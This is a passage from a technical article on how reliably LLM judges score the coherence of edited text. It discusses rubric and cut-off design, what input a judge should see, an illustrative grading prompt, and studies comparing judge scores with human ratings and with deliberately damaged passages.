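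Edits above the cut-off were more accurate in every category, but most of the edits below it were fine too. If 200 of 1,000 Wikipedia edits scored below 9, the filter would discard 26 bad edits and 174 good ones. This would raise accuracy from 95% to 97% but remove 18% of the good edits.

That trade can make sense for training data, because a model can always produce more edits. It would be a poor one for a tool that checks a person's work, since about seven of every eight Wikipedia edits the tool flagged would be accurate. For LaTeX, the score may have barely separated good edits from bad ones. If the evaluators checked 100 edits on each side of the cut-off, the four-point gap would be no larger than its standard error.

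The remaining errors affect testing as well as training. Zeng and colleagues hold back a tenth of InstrEditBench as a test set and score editing models by how much their output overlaps with the accepted edits. If 3% to 10% of those edits are wrong, a model that follows the request correctly will sometimes score lower for it.

### Why the cut-off is 9

A cut-off of 8 let through edits with small formatting changes that nobody had requested, such as stray spaces, probably because the scale was undefined. An edit that does what the user requested but adds one stray space is nearly perfect, and a judge with no other guidance might well give it an 8. Raising the cut-off to 9 removes such edits, but it also removes edits that lost two points for any other reason.

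A dangling reference can change what a reader believes, while a stray space has almost no effect on coherence. Both affect only a word or two, so a judge might treat them as equally minor. The rubric has to distinguish them, because a stricter cut-off cannot separate two faults if the judge gives them the same score.

A cut-off also needs an exact rule for scores that land on it. *Position* (Gupta, Nutter and colleagues, 2026) measured how often chatbots gave answers at odds with human values, defined as answers with an alignment score below 30 out of 100. With whole-number scores, one model's rate was 26.9% if a score of exactly 30 did not count and 42.0% if it did. Averaging the possible scores, weighted by probability, gave a rate of 32.7% under both rules, because the averages rarely landed exactly on 30. DiffEval could have the same problem. Three of the four sample edits in its paper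 scored exactly 9 and the other scored 10, so a cut-off of "above 9" would have kept only one.

### Separating coherence from other qualities

A prompt can explicitly exclude correctness from the coherence score. Gupta and colleagues used such a prompt to set aside garbled answers before they measured alignment. The judge reads a question and an answer and rates the answer's coherence from 0 to 100. Under the prompt's instructions, a completely incorrect answer could still score 100.

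This prompt comes much closer to measuring coherence than DiffEval's does, but it has faults too. The judge must also ignore whether the answer is "logical", although logical relations between sentences are one of the main sources of coherence. The description of a perfect 100 rules out hallucinations (invented facts), so correctness still affects the score.

The descriptions are also too coarse for edits. A score of 0 means text that is not valid English, and 50 means a rambling, rather confused answer. The edited committee passage is neither, so it belongs between 50 and 100, but the prompt gives no guidance on where. It would easily score above 50, as Gupta and colleagues require, because that threshold was meant only to remove gibberish, which it does.

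Another approach is to score several qualities separately. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *UltraX*, graded edits that clean up web pages by removing menus, adverts and other clutter, so that language models can learn from the remaining text. Their judge reads the original and the cleaned text together and gives five scores from 0 to 2, which add up to a total out of 10. They used it to compare their own system, UltraX, with an older one called ProX-C on 80,000 web documents:

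| Sub-score | What earns a 2 | UltraX | ProX-C | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise removal | All the clutter is gone | 1.85 | 1.71 | 73% |
| No over-editing | Clean text is untouched | 1.99 | 1.97 | 97% |
| Content preservation | No useful content is missing | 1.96 | 1.90 | 89% |
| Format integrity | Headings, lists and tables are intact | 1.99 | 1.95 | 96% |
| Valueless-content detection | Worthless pages, and only those, are gone | 1.82 | 1.64 | 76% |

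UltraX scored 9.60 in total and ProX-C scored 9.17. About three quarters of the difference comes from the sub-scores for noise removal and the detection of worthless pages, which the totals alone could not show. Over-editing and preservation are also scored separately, so an editor loses marks on the first for rewriting clean sentences and on the second for deleting useful paragraphs.

The prompt labels over-editing as the most important quality but gives it the same weight in the total as the other sub-scores, 2 points out of 10. The two systems also tied on over-editing in 97% of documents, with averages close to the maximum. Perhaps neither system rewrote much clean text, or perhaps the judge failed to notice when they did, and the scores alone don't show which.

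The comparison's setup also favours UltraX. Zhao and colleagues used the same rubric to improve the prompts used to create UltraX's training examples, and the final judge, DeepSeek-V3.2, had also written the cleaned texts in those examples. A test without a judge provides better evidence for UltraX. Language models trained on its version of one web collection averaged 46.1% on ten standard benchmarks, against 45.1% for models trained on ProX-C's version.

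None of the five sub-scores measures coherence. If the judge treated the disclosure sentence as clutter, the careless committee edit would earn 10 out of 10. The careful edit would probably earn 9, because an unnecessary word change loses a point for over-editing. As with DiffEval, the incoherent version would score higher. A rubric that penalises unrequested changes needs either an exception for repairs that the requested change makes necessary, or a separate coherence score to measure what those repairs achieve.

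### What the judge should see

The choice of input determines which faults a judge can find, however good the rubric is. The four main options are:

| Input | What the judge can check | What it may miss |
|---|---|---|
| Edited text alone | Whether the final text holds together | Whether the edit caused a fault or the fault was already there |
| Both versions in full | Everything, in principle | Small changes, which it has to find for itself |
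| Diff alone | The change and the lines around it | A distant sentence that depended on the changed text |
| Diff plus a full version | The change and its effect on the whole text | Faults far from the change, if it reads the rest carelessly |

A judge given only the edited text could detect the broken reference in the committee passage, but not whether the latest edit caused it. Grading the edited text alone is acceptable for deciding whether a document is ready to publish, but unfair to an editor who fixed a comma in an already incoherent text.

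Showing the judge both versions solves this problem, but the judge then has to find the edit. If one sentence is deleted from a 2,000-word report, the judge has to read about 4,000 words to find it.

Showing the judge only a diff uses the fewest tokens but is the riskiest option for scoring coherence, since the diff can leave out the sentence that the edit damaged. Diffs also handle moved text badly. When an editor moves a paragraph, most diffs show a deletion in one place and an insertion in another, which a judge may mistake for lost content and an unrelated addition.

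Giving the judge a diff and a full version of the text works best for most purposes. DiffEval pairs the diff with the original, so the judge has to reconstruct the edited text instead of seeing it as a reader would. The original also still contains the deleted disclosure sentence, which could make "the latter" look clear. Pairing the diff with the edited text avoids both problems, costs about the same, and still shows the judge what the editor removed.

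No experiment described here compares those two pairings. Zeng and colleagues' gain from 85% to 94% came from replacing the edited text with a diff, but their evaluators checked only whether the edit matched the request, a task well suited to a diff. When a judge is scoring coherence, removing the edited text could easily make the grading worse.

Long documents and repeated edits cause further problems. FineEdit's models split texts that are too long for them, apply the request to each piece independently and join the results. A reference from one piece to another can break even though each piece looks fine, so the judge should read the joined text. On Wikipedia text, the average BLEU score of FineEdit's best model fell from 0.85 for single edits to 0.70 for several edits in a row. Zeng and colleagues attribute the drop to errors that build up across edits. A judge that compares only the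 last two versions would treat earlier errors as part of the original, so someone also needs to compare the final version with the first.

A diff may also contain many unrelated changes, and a single score doesn't show which of them made the document worse. *Actionable Feedback* divides a diff into "atomic edits", each the smallest change that serves a single purpose, and uses GPT-5.5 to extract and label them from clinical notes. The model reads the note before and after editing, along with the patient's earlier records. Its labels matched expert judgement in 75% of cases on whether an edit changed clinical content, 78% on whether the records supported it (for notes drafted by one of the three models tested), and 52% on whether it reflected personal preference.

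Dividing a diff by purpose suits coherence better than dividing it by location. The careful committee edit consists of a deletion and a word change in different sentences. Each would look harmful if graded separately, because the deletion alone leaves "the latter" with nothing to refer to, and "the other" makes no sense while the text still describes both proposals. The changes are fine together, and they count as one atomic edit because they serve one purpose.

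### An illustrative prompt

The example prompt below applies these points to a scale of 1 to 5. Nobody has tested it against human ratings.

```
Grade how coherent a document is after an edit.

You will receive:
DOCUMENT: the full text after the edit.
CHANGES: a list of what the edit changed, with line numbers.
  [old -> new]  replaced text
  [-old-]       deleted text
  [+new+]       inserted text
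Moved text appears as a deletion in one place and an insertion
in another.

A document is coherent if its sentences connect and form an organised whole. After an edit, the judge should check that expressions such as "it", "the latter" and "as noted above" still refer clearly to something in the document, and that linking words such as "therefore", "however" and "second" still fit what comes before them. The judge should also check that the document still explains each term before relying on it, that the points still come in a sensible order, and that no part contradicts or needlessly repeats another.

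A judge grading a diff should be told to read the whole document, including parts far from the changes, and to grade only problems that the edit caused or made worse. It should be told to ignore spelling, grammar, style and factual accuracy, as well as whether the edit was a good idea and what anyone asked for.

First, quote each passage that the edit made harder to follow and
explain the problem in one sentence. If there are none, write
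"None". Then choose a score:

5  The edit causes no coherence problem.
4  The edit causes a minor problem, such as an abrupt transition,
   but the meaning is clear on a first reading.
3  A reader has to reread a passage, but the rest of the document
   makes its meaning clear.
2  A reader cannot tell what a passage means, or will probably
   misunderstand it. The rest of the document is still coherent.
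1  The document is no longer coherent as a whole. For example, its
   conclusion depends on a part that the edit removed, or several
   passages are impossible to follow.

If more than one description fits, give the lowest score.
End with a line containing only "Score:" and a whole number.

DOCUMENT:
<edited text>

CHANGES:
<diff>
```

A judge that followed this prompt would give the careless committee edit a 2 and quote "Members preferred the latter", because a reader will probably misunderstand that sentence. If the passage continued with "The disclosure rule takes effect in May", a reader could work out what the members had preferred, and the score would be 3. The careful edit would get a 5, since the prompt doesn't penalize extra changes.

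Each description concerns what happens to a reader, which is easier to check than a label such as "fairly coherent". Choosing between 2 and 3 still takes judgement, because readers differ in how much they will work out for themselves. The quoted passages help because if the judge gives a 2 and quotes a sentence that reads well, a person can see at once that the score is wrong.

The prompt leaves out the edit request because a text's coherence doesn't depend on what the user asked for. A judge that sees the request may instead grade how well the edit follows it, as DiffEval's wording encourages. Instruction-following should have its own prompt, containing the original, the request and the diff. The careless committee edit would then get full marks for following the request and a 2 for coherence. Adding or averaging the two scores would hide the lack of coherence.

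## How well the scores agree with human raters

Nobody has compared the illustrative prompt's scores with human ratings, and few studies have tested any judge on the coherence of edits. Most of the evidence comes from studies of summaries and chatbot replies. Some newer studies cover revised text, but their human raters usually assessed something close to coherence, such as organisation, or chose the version they preferred.

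### Summaries and chatbot replies

In the comparison by Liu and colleagues, G-Eval with GPT-4 as the judge had a rho of 0.582 for coherence on SummEval, just above the 0.575 of UniEval, the best earlier measure. UniEval is a medium-sized model that assesses a text by answering questions about it. The difference of 0.007 is probably noise, because when Yamamoto and Kuroki (2026), in *PRISM*, tested newer judges on the same 100 articles, their 95% confidence intervals extended about 0.03 on either side of each correlation. G-Eval's clear gains over UniEval were on relevance (0.547 against 0.426) and factual consistency (0.507 against 0.446).

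On the chatbot replies in Topical-Chat, G-Eval's coherence scores had a much higher rank correlation with human ratings than UniEval's (Spearman's rho of 0.605 versus 0.455), but the linear correlations were nearly the same (Pearson's *r* of 0.594 for G-Eval and 0.602 for UniEval).

On SummEval, G-Eval's coherence scores have a Kendall's tau of 0.457 with the experts' scores. Ignoring ties, this means the judge and the experts put about 73% of pairs of summaries in the same order ((1 + 0.457)/2 ≈ 0.73), compared with 50% for guessing.

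These correlations only compare summaries of the same article. If a judge scored every summary of one football report a point too low, its correlation would not change, because the summaries would stay in the same order. Someone checking edits usually has one edit of each document and compares its score with a pass mark. The judge therefore has to score different documents on the same scale, which these correlations do not measure.

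### Newer judges on the same ratings

Small models now do about as well on coherence as GPT-4 did in 2023. *SLMJury* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) tested 16 open models that can run on a single graphics card. On SummEval coherence, rho was 0.619 for Phi-4 and 0.599 for Qwen3-14B. These figures are not directly comparable with G-Eval's because *SLMJury* calculated rho over all 1,600 summaries at once, so a judge that was too harsh on one article would get a lower rho.

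Laddha and colleagues also converted each score to a pass (4 or more) or a fail and calculated Cohen's kappa. The kappas were much lower than the rank correlations, which can happen when a judge gives lower or higher scores than human raters do.

A model that judges well on one task may not do so on another, so results for summaries may not apply to edited documents. Phi-4 was the most accurate of the 16 models at marking answers right or wrong, but came ninth at scoring conversations, where larger models supplied the reference scores.

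Yamamoto and Kuroki ran G-Eval with a much stronger judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, and got a rho of 0.721 on SummEval. This figure isn't directly comparable with the 0.514 that Liu and colleagues reported as GPT-4's average. Liu and colleagues calculated a correlation for each of the four criteria and averaged the results, while Yamamoto and Kuroki averaged the four ratings of each summary first and then calculated one correlation. Averaging ratings cancels some of the raters' random errors, so the second method tends to give a higher figure even if the judge is no better. Because the 0.721 combines all four criteria, it also doesn't show how well the judge scored coherence.

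Another problem is that SummEval has been public since 2020, and Yamamoto and Kuroki acknowledge that they cannot rule out that a model saw it during training. On HANNA, a set of short stories that three people rated on six criteria, the same judge had a rho of 0.587. The published figures for coherence are still around 0.6, although the newer judges may well be better at scoring it.

### Revisions of scientific paragraphs

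The most detailed evidence on edited text comes from ParaReval, a dataset Jourdan and colleagues built from 258 paragraphs of scientific articles. Each paragraph came with two revision instructions and the article authors' own revision. Six models carried out the instructions, and ten annotators compared the models' revisions in 1,548 pairs. The annotators were three professors and seven PhD students, all with experience writing papers in the field.

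For each pair, the raters recorded whether each revision followed the instruction, which revisions were acceptable, and which they would rather put in their own paper. They were not asked about coherence. The closest question, about moderate rewrites, was which version most improved "the readability and structure". Agreement on that question (kappa) was 0.48, higher than the 0.33 for overall preference.

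Jourdan and colleagues then scored the same revisions automatically. In the table below, human preference and pairwise preference are the shares of comparisons that each system won. The direct scores and pairwise preferences are averages over five judges: Mistral 7B, two sizes of Llama 3, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o. BLEU measures overlap with the authors' revision, and edit distance measures how much the system changed the original.

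| System | Human preference | Pairwise judges | Direct score | BLEU | Edit distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58.3% | 50.9% | 4.743 | 49.3 | 197 |
| Llama 3 70B | 53.7% | 59.3% | 4.784 | 46.8 | 235 |
| GPT-4o mini | 52.1% | 50.5% | 4.750 | 51.7 | 175 |
| Llama 3 8B | 46.1% | 58.9% | 4.789 | 41.7 | 270 |
| Mistral 7B | 42.8% | 65.0% | 4.816 | 27.8 | 343 |
| CoEdIT-XL | 3.3% | 6.2% | 3.385 | 50.2 | 191 |
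| Unedited copy | – | – | – | 66.0 | 0 |

An unedited copy of the paragraph scored better than all six systems on BLEU and on four of the five other similarity measures. The exception was GLEU, which penalises an editor for leaving text unchanged when the reference changes it. Writers keep much of their wording when they revise, so a copy shares most of its words with the finished version, and any new wording risks making the text less similar to it.

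CoEdIT-XL benefited from the same effect. It mostly fixed grammar and typos and sometimes deleted far too much. The annotators rarely preferred it, but its BLEU score was the second best of the six systems.

### How often the judges chose the same revision

Jourdan and colleagues measured how often each method gave the same result as the annotators: the first revision, the second, or a tie.

| Method | Same result as humans | Kappa |
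|---|---|---|
| LLM judges, pairwise comparison | 56.4% | 0.247 |
| ParaPLUIE | 55.1% | 0.218 |
| GLEU | 50.4% | 0.138 |
| LLM judges, direct scoring | 43.6% | 0.181 |
| ROUGE-L | 41.4% | −0.013 |
| Random choice | 33.4% | 0.003 |

Pairwise comparison agreed best with human raters, slightly ahead of ParaPLUIE, which uses a small language model to check whether two passages mean the same thing. ParaPLUIE processed the dataset in 11 minutes, compared with 82 minutes for pairwise judging with Mistral 7B.

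Direct scoring did badly largely because it produced too many ties. The annotators called 14.5% of pairs a tie, but the five judges gave both revisions the same score in 40% of pairs on average. Even if those pairs included every human tie and the judges were right about all the remaining pairs, they could have matched only 74% of the human results. Pairwise judges declared a tie in only 3% of pairs, so they missed most of the human ties.

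Agreement with the annotators depended more on the difficulty of the pair than on the method. In 530 pairs, only one of the two revisions followed the instruction, and the pairwise judges picked it 82.1% of the time. In another 214 pairs, both followed the instruction but only one was acceptable, and measures that used the authors' revision as a reference did better than the judges. Every method did poorly on the remaining 575 pairs, where both revisions were acceptable and the annotators preferred one.

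The judges did poorly when both revisions had followed the instruction. Overall, they matched about 873 of the 1,548 human results, but about 435 of those matches were in the easy pairs. Some of the remaining 438 may have been ties, so in the 789 harder pairs where the annotators had a preference, the judges agreed with them between 49% and 56% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

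The careful and careless committee edits would be one of these harder pairs, since both follow the instruction. Deletions were also the type of revision where GLEU and SARI, which both use a reference, did at least as well as the pairwise judges, because the reference shows what to delete.

The five judges date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. *RAVEL* (2026) reports that its judge agreed with human raters on 90% of pairs in an editing task. The raters scored texts from 1 to 5, and the researchers paired texts that different models had written for the same instruction. Some pairs probably differed widely in quality, which makes them easier to judge.

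The two studies also differ on how much a reference helps the judge. In *RAVEL*, removing a high-quality reference reduced agreement more than any other change to the judge's prompt. In *ParaReval*, adding one changed pairwise agreement from 56.4% to 56.3% and raised agreement in direct scoring only to 45.7%. One possible reason is that a reference mainly helps a judge recognise a bad text and is less useful for choosing between two good ones.

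### Compressed scores and heavier revisions

Five of the six systems in ParaReval had average direct scores between 4.74 and 4.82. CoEdIT-XL was far below them, so the scores identified the one really poor editor, but they were much less useful for choosing among the others. The annotators liked Mistral 7B least of those five, even though it had the highest score, and most preferred GPT-4o, which had the lowest. Rho between the judges' order of the five and the annotators' order is −0.9, almost a complete reversal.

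A gap of 0.07 points between first and fifth place is too small to base a choice on. Pairwise comparison produced larger gaps but was not much more accurate. It also put Mistral 7B first, and its ranking had a rho of −0.5 with the human ranking of the five.

Jourdan and colleagues suggest that the judges may have favoured heavier revisions. Mistral 7B changed the text most. Across the five systems, edit distance correlates with the judges' ranking at rho = 0.9 for both direct scoring and pairwise comparison, but with human preference at rho = −0.7. CoEdIT-XL is an exception, since it changed the text about as much as GPT-4o and did very badly, but its frequent failure to follow the instruction would explain that.

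Five systems are too few to establish a cause. Some other quality of Mistral's revisions may have raised their scores. A test would need several equally good versions of one revision that change the original text by different amounts.

*Don't Count the Edits, Judge by the Outcome Alone* (2026), a study of grammar correction, found no sign that its judges favoured excessive rewriting. Human annotators agreed with the judges in seven of the eight cases where the judges preferred a rewrite to a lighter correction. But eight cases is a very small sample, and correcting a sentence leaves less room for heavy editing than revising a paragraph. The risk of this bias is serious enough to justify checking, when comparing editing systems, whether scores rise with the amount of change.

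### Revised essays and stitched stories

Bai, Muller and colleagues (2026), in *iRULER*, provide a comparison that is closer to coherence. iRULER is a writing tool that uses GPT-4.1 to score an essay against a rubric and suggest improvements. Two experienced English tutors used the same rubric to grade 96 essays that people had revised with iRULER or a simpler feedback tool. The judge's agreement with the tutors, measured by quadratic-weighted kappa, was:

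| Criterion | Judge and tutors | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Content | 0.53 | 0.35–0.69 |
| Organisation | 0.58 | 0.44–0.70 |
| Vocabulary | 0.66 | 0.51–0.79 |
| Language use | 0.73 | 0.61–0.83 |
| Total score | 0.88 | 0.81–0.92 |

Organisation is the criterion closest to coherence, so its figure of 0.58 is the most relevant one for a developer who needs a coherence score. The judge did better on vocabulary and language use, which a reader can assess mostly sentence by sentence. Agreement on the total score is higher than on any single criterion, partly because some of the judge's errors cancel out when it is too generous on one criterion and too harsh on another.

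The tutors agreed with each other more closely than with the judge. On the 24 essays that both tutors graded, their agreement on organisation was 0.82 by Krippendorff's alpha, another measure on which 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. The interval is wide, from 0.58 to 0.96, and alpha is not quite the same statistic as weighted kappa. Even so, the tutors' disagreement with each other probably explains only part of their disagreement with the judge.

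Randomness in the judge is also an unlikely explanation. Bai and colleagues had the judge score a separate set of 640 student essays five times each. The repeated scores for organisation had an alpha of 0.86, while agreement with expert ratings was 0.57, almost the same as in the smaller study. The judge read whole essays instead of diffs, so both results are about the finished text, not the effect of an edit.

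Pham, Russell and colleagues (2025) ran a harder test in *Stitching random text fragments into long-form narratives*. They had models build short stories mainly from passages of unrelated books, then lightly edit them for coherence. Like a careless edit, this can leave fluent sentences that don't belong together. GPT-4.1 and three human annotators judged whether each of 30 stories was coherent.

The judge agreed with the majority of the annotators on 70% of the stories. However, 71% of the annotators' votes were for "coherent", so a judge that always answered "coherent" would have done about as well. The correlation between the judge and the majority was 0.22, with a wide 95% interval of about −0.15 to 0.54 because there were only 30 stories, so the true correlation may be zero.

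The annotators did not agree much with each other either. Their Fleiss' kappa, a form of kappa for three or more raters, was 0.189. Pham and colleagues attribute such low values to unbalanced labels, which raise chance agreement. This explains the relevance ratings well, since 92% of those votes were positive, but it is less convincing for coherence, where 71% were. At 71%, two annotators would agree by chance 59% of the time (0.71² + 0.29² ≈ 0.59). A kappa of 0.189 means they agreed about 67% of the time, not much more than chance.

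### When people disagree with each other

Unreliable human ratings limit a judge's percentage agreement as well as its correlation. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), 288 participants compared pairs of written arguments, and two participants agreed on the better argument only 56% of the time. Suppose one argument in each pair really is better, and each person independently picks it with the same probability *p*. Two people then agree with probability *p*² + (1 − *p*)², which equals 0.56 when *p* is about 0.67. A perfect judge would therefore match a single participant on only about 67% of pairs.

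Some of the disagreement in ParaReval must have the same cause, because about 92% of its pairs had only one annotator. The pairwise judges' kappa with the annotators was 0.25, and the annotators' kappa with each other was 0.33, which is itself low. The two figures come from slightly different sets of answers, but they suggest that the judges agreed with the annotators not much less than the annotators agreed with each other.

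Low agreement among human raters also makes it easier to claim that a judge is as good as a person. *STATe-of-Thoughts* left out one participant at a time and compared how well that person and the judge agreed with the rest. The judge did at least as well as the person 84% of the time, and it matched the majority on 72% of pairs. The paper concludes that the judge was well aligned with human judgement. The majority result partly supports this, but a judge can easily do better than individuals who barely agree with each other.

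Human ratings can't validate a judge's scores when the raters agree with each other no more than chance would predict. *AEGIX PULSE* (Zhao, Chen and Chen, 2026) had this problem when it tested a system that writes and revises social-media posts. The LLM judge scored every post three times, and its repeated scores agreed well, with weighted values of 0.71 for task fit, 0.78 for brand consistency and 0.82 for carrying out a requested revision. Two human reviewers graded a subset of the posts, and the weighted kappa between them was 0 for both task fit and brand consistency.

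A kappa of exactly 0 on two criteria is unusual, but it can happen when a reviewer gives every post the same score. A third reviewer then settled the large disagreements. The final human scores favoured the same version of the system as the judge in only one of the study's four comparisons. All the differences were small enough that chance could explain the reversals, so the human scores can't show whether the judge was right. The judge's steady scores show only that it was reliable. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) cites a study in which two small judges gave highly repeatable scores that correlated only weakly with a human panel's.

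Human raters agree more easily when some of the texts are clearly bad, and their agreement can be very low when all the texts are competent. Liu and colleagues cite a comparison of summaries written by professionals and by GPT-3.5, in which the annotators' agreement had an alpha of only 0.07. Modern editing systems rarely produce gibberish, so studies of their output are likely to face the same problem.

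Agreement also depends on the question the judge is asked. The judge in *Edit Recommendation* had a high kappa partly because its question usually has a clear answer. It voted three times on each pair, and it matched the annotator on 95% of the pairs where its votes were unanimous but on only two of the four where they were split. *Don't Count the Edits, Judge by the Outcome Alone* found the same pattern with three judges and four annotators. The annotators agreed more, both with each other and with the judges, on pairs where the judges were unanimous.

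The iRULER study shows that experienced tutors with a detailed rubric can agree about organisation. A validation study should report agreement between human raters alongside the judge's agreement with humans, for the same criterion and kind of text. Otherwise, a kappa of 0.3 between judge and human could mean that the judge is poor, that the annotators are inconsistent, or both.

### Averages and single documents

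Many studies average a judge's scores for each system and check whether the averages rank the systems in the same order as human ratings do. This agreement can be almost perfect even when the judge's scores for individual documents are unreliable.

A judge that is too noisy to decide whether a particular edit needs fixing can still be excellent for choosing between two editors, if it scores many documents from each. Suppose one editor's work deserves a 4 on every document and another's deserves a 3.5. The judge's scores are right on average, but each has a random error with a standard deviation of one point. If the judge scores one document from each editor, it ranks the editors correctly 64% of the time. If it scores 100 documents from each, the average scores rank them correctly more than 99.9% of the time.

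Averaging scores over documents or repeated runs doesn't remove systematic errors. Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, model part of the gap between LLM and human ratings as a consistent effect of features such as text length. If a judge favours longer texts and one system always writes more, that system will keep its advantage however many documents the judge scores. Two judges with the same preference will also agree with each other. *MMLDSum-LLM* (2026) reports a rho of 0.894 between GPT-4o's and GPT-5's overall rankings of 24 summarisation systems, and treats this as support for using both as judges. The comparison involves no human ratings, so it can't rule out a shared bias.

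A high correlation with human averages may depend on one bad system. Across all six systems in ParaReval, Pearson's *r* between the direct scores and human preference is 0.95, but only because CoEdIT-XL is far below the others on both measures. Without CoEdIT-XL, the judges' ranking is nearly the reverse of the human one.

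## Whether the score falls when an edit does damage

Researchers can also test a judge without human scores for every document. They damage a sound text in a known way and check whether its score falls. Scoring the same text repeatedly can't replace this test, because a judge that gives every document a 4 is consistent but misses the damage.

### Invariance and sensitivity

Chen and colleagues express their two conditions for a valid judge as probabilities. Let *J*(*x*) be the judge's verdict on a text *x*, such as pass or fail, and let *T*(*x*) be the text after an edit *T*.

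- Invariance, *S*, is the probability that *J*(*T*(*x*)) = *J*(*x*) when the edit leaves the relevant quality unchanged.
- Sensitivity, *R*, is the probability that *J*(*T*(*x*)) ≠ *J*(*x*) when the edit changes that quality.

Suppose a tester makes 100 harmless edits and 100 damaging ones. If the verdict stays the same after 95 of the harmless edits and changes after 30 of the damaging ones, *S* is 0.95 and *R* is 0.30.

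Any combination of *S* and *R* is possible, because *S* is measured on the harmless edits and *R* on the damaging ones. The judge that always gives a score of 4 has an *S* of 1 and an *R* of 0. A judge that changes its verdict after every edit, however trivial, has an *S* of 0 and an *R* of 1. An average would give both of these useless judges 0.5, so Chen and colleagues always report the two numbers together.

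*What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) describes a 32-billion-parameter open model that was sensitive but not invariant. Asked to catch answers that cited a document after a newer one had replaced it, the model flagged almost every old citation, including those in control answers without this fault. It would have scored very well on a test made up only of faulty answers.

Both numbers also depend on the pass mark. Suppose a judge gives a text 4.2, a harmless rewording of it 4.0 and a damaged version 3.4. If the pass mark is 3, all three pass and the damage goes undetected. At 3.8 only the damaged version fails, and at 4.1 the harmless rewording fails too. To compare judges fairly, Chen and colleagues asked each one for a graded score and used pass marks at which *S* was at least 0.90.

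### Seven judges and claims that go too far

Chen and colleagues tested whether seven judges could tell, in four domains, when a scientific claim goes further than its evidence. An edit can cause this by widening the claim or by strengthening it. Suppose a study supports the sentence "The drug may lower blood pressure in older adults". Changing "older adults" to "adults" widens the claim to people the study did not include. Deleting "may" strengthens the claim by leaving less room for doubt.

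One model wrote the edits, and a model from a different family checked that each made only the intended change. Three human annotators, who did not know which sentence had been edited, then decided whether the claim had grown. An edit stayed in the test only if most of them thought it had the intended effect, which left 246 of the 288 damaging edits and 96 of the 190 harmless ones. Pairs of annotators agreed about 85% of the time on average.

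This table shows how often each type of edit changed the judges' verdicts:

| Edit | Effect on the claim | Verdicts changed |
|---|---|---|
| Extend it to a neighbouring domain | Wider | 0.445 |
| Strengthen a quantifier ("some" to "all") | Wider | 0.445 |
| Restate one observation as a general property | Wider | 0.358 |
| Widen the population | Wider | 0.299 |
| Remove a condition | Stronger | 0.379 |
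| Add an intensifier | Stronger | 0.235 |
| Remove a hedge | Stronger | 0.210 |
| Reorder the clauses | None | 0.084 |
| Change the register | None | 0.053 |
| Change the format | None | 0.029 |

Averaged over the judges, *S* was 0.945 and *R* was 0.319, so the judges missed about two thirds of the edits that should have changed their verdicts. Claude Haiku 4.5 was the most sensitive, with an *R* of 0.561, and Llama 4 Scout was the least sensitive, with 0.093. A test of invariance alone or repeatability alone would have ranked these two in the wrong order, because Llama 4 Scout had the higher *S* (0.979 against 0.917) and the higher agreement between repeated grades (0.97 against 0.41).

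All seven judges caught widened claims more often than strengthened ones (0.383 versus 0.262 on average), though for one judge the gap was only 0.003. The size of the edits does not explain this, since the median change in length was about 5% for both groups. However, the judges caught one type of strengthening, removing a condition, more often than two of the four types of widening.

The judges could be better or worse than these averages suggest. Most of the seven are small or low-cost models, and stronger ones might be more sensitive. A judge's score may also fall without crossing the cut-off, which counts as no change. But *S* is probably too high, because Chen and colleagues dropped two types of supposedly harmless edit, padding and added detail, when the annotators could not agree about them. Some of the early padding added content, since a phrase such as "as is well known" makes a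 claim. Anyone who builds a coherence test could also mistake such padding for a harmless edit.

High agreement with human labels can hide this kind of insensitivity. Chen and colleagues also built a predictor that used only surface features such as length and punctuation. It matched 67.4% of the human votes in MT-Bench, a widely used set of chatbot comparisons, where guessing would match 50%. A judge could therefore do fairly well on that benchmark without responding to the content of the answers.

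None of these figures measures how sensitive judges are to damage to coherence. Deleting "may" can leave a claim unsupported without making the text less coherent, and then the coherence score should stay the same. Testing whether coherence judges are equally insensitive requires edits that damage coherence.

### Damaging coherence directly

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built such a test in *Coherence-Aware Distributional Evaluation of Open-Ended Text Generation*, using 500 passages of 100 to 400 words from web text, Wikipedia articles and Reddit posts. They damaged the passages in nine ways and, as a harmless control, had a model paraphrase them without changing their claims or logic. Two judges, both running on the open model Qwen3.5-27B, scored the results. One was G-Eval, with its usual coherence criterion and weighted scores. The other, a direct judge, gave a whole number from 0 to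 10 for logical consistency, flow and overall quality.

The table shows how far the average score of damaged passages differed from that of undamaged human passages, relative to the differences that arise by chance between two undamaged sets. It covers eight of the nine types of damage, each at its most severe.

| Change to the passages | G-Eval | Direct judge |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences from unrelated documents mixed in | 77.6 | 53.0 |
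| Sentences repeated | 62.2 | 42.6 |
| Words shuffled | 49.2 | 40.0 |
| Sentences shuffled | 41.4 | 28.1 |
| Transitions broken | 33.9 | 26.0 |
| Topic drifts | 18.8 | 16.9 |
| Contradiction added | 9.9 | 16.2 |
| Cause and effect reversed | 5.2 | 9.5 |
| Harmless paraphrase | 0.6 | 0.3 |

Both judges detected all nine types and barely reacted to the paraphrases, a much better result than the one for scientific claims. But these are averages over hundreds of passages, which can reveal a shift too small to matter in a single document. A rough calculation for G-Eval and reversed causes shows how small, assuming 500 passages in each set and normally distributed scores:

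- The difference between two averages of 500 scores has a standard error of √(2/500), or 0.063 standard deviations of the individual scores.
- The study uses absolute differences. By chance these average 0.8 standard errors, with a standard deviation of 0.6.
- A shift of 5.2 is therefore 0.8 + 5.2 × 0.6, or 3.9 standard errors. That is about 0.25 standard deviations of the individual scores.

A passage with reversed causes would then score below a randomly chosen sound passage only about 57% of the time, compared with 50% if the damage had no effect on the score. The same calculation gives 62% for contradictions and 88% for shuffled sentences. Comparing a document with its earlier version should work better, because differences between documents cancel out. Even so, a single coherence score is weak evidence that an edit did not introduce a contradiction.

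G-Eval was more sensitive than the direct judge to disorder and less sensitive to contradictions. This may be because G-Eval's criterion is mainly about whether the sentences build into an organised whole, while the direct judge's prompt lists self-contradiction as one reason for giving a 0. UniEval, the older measure that G-Eval narrowly beat in 2023, could not distinguish contradictions or reversed causes from a harmless paraphrase.

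### Contradictions and broken references

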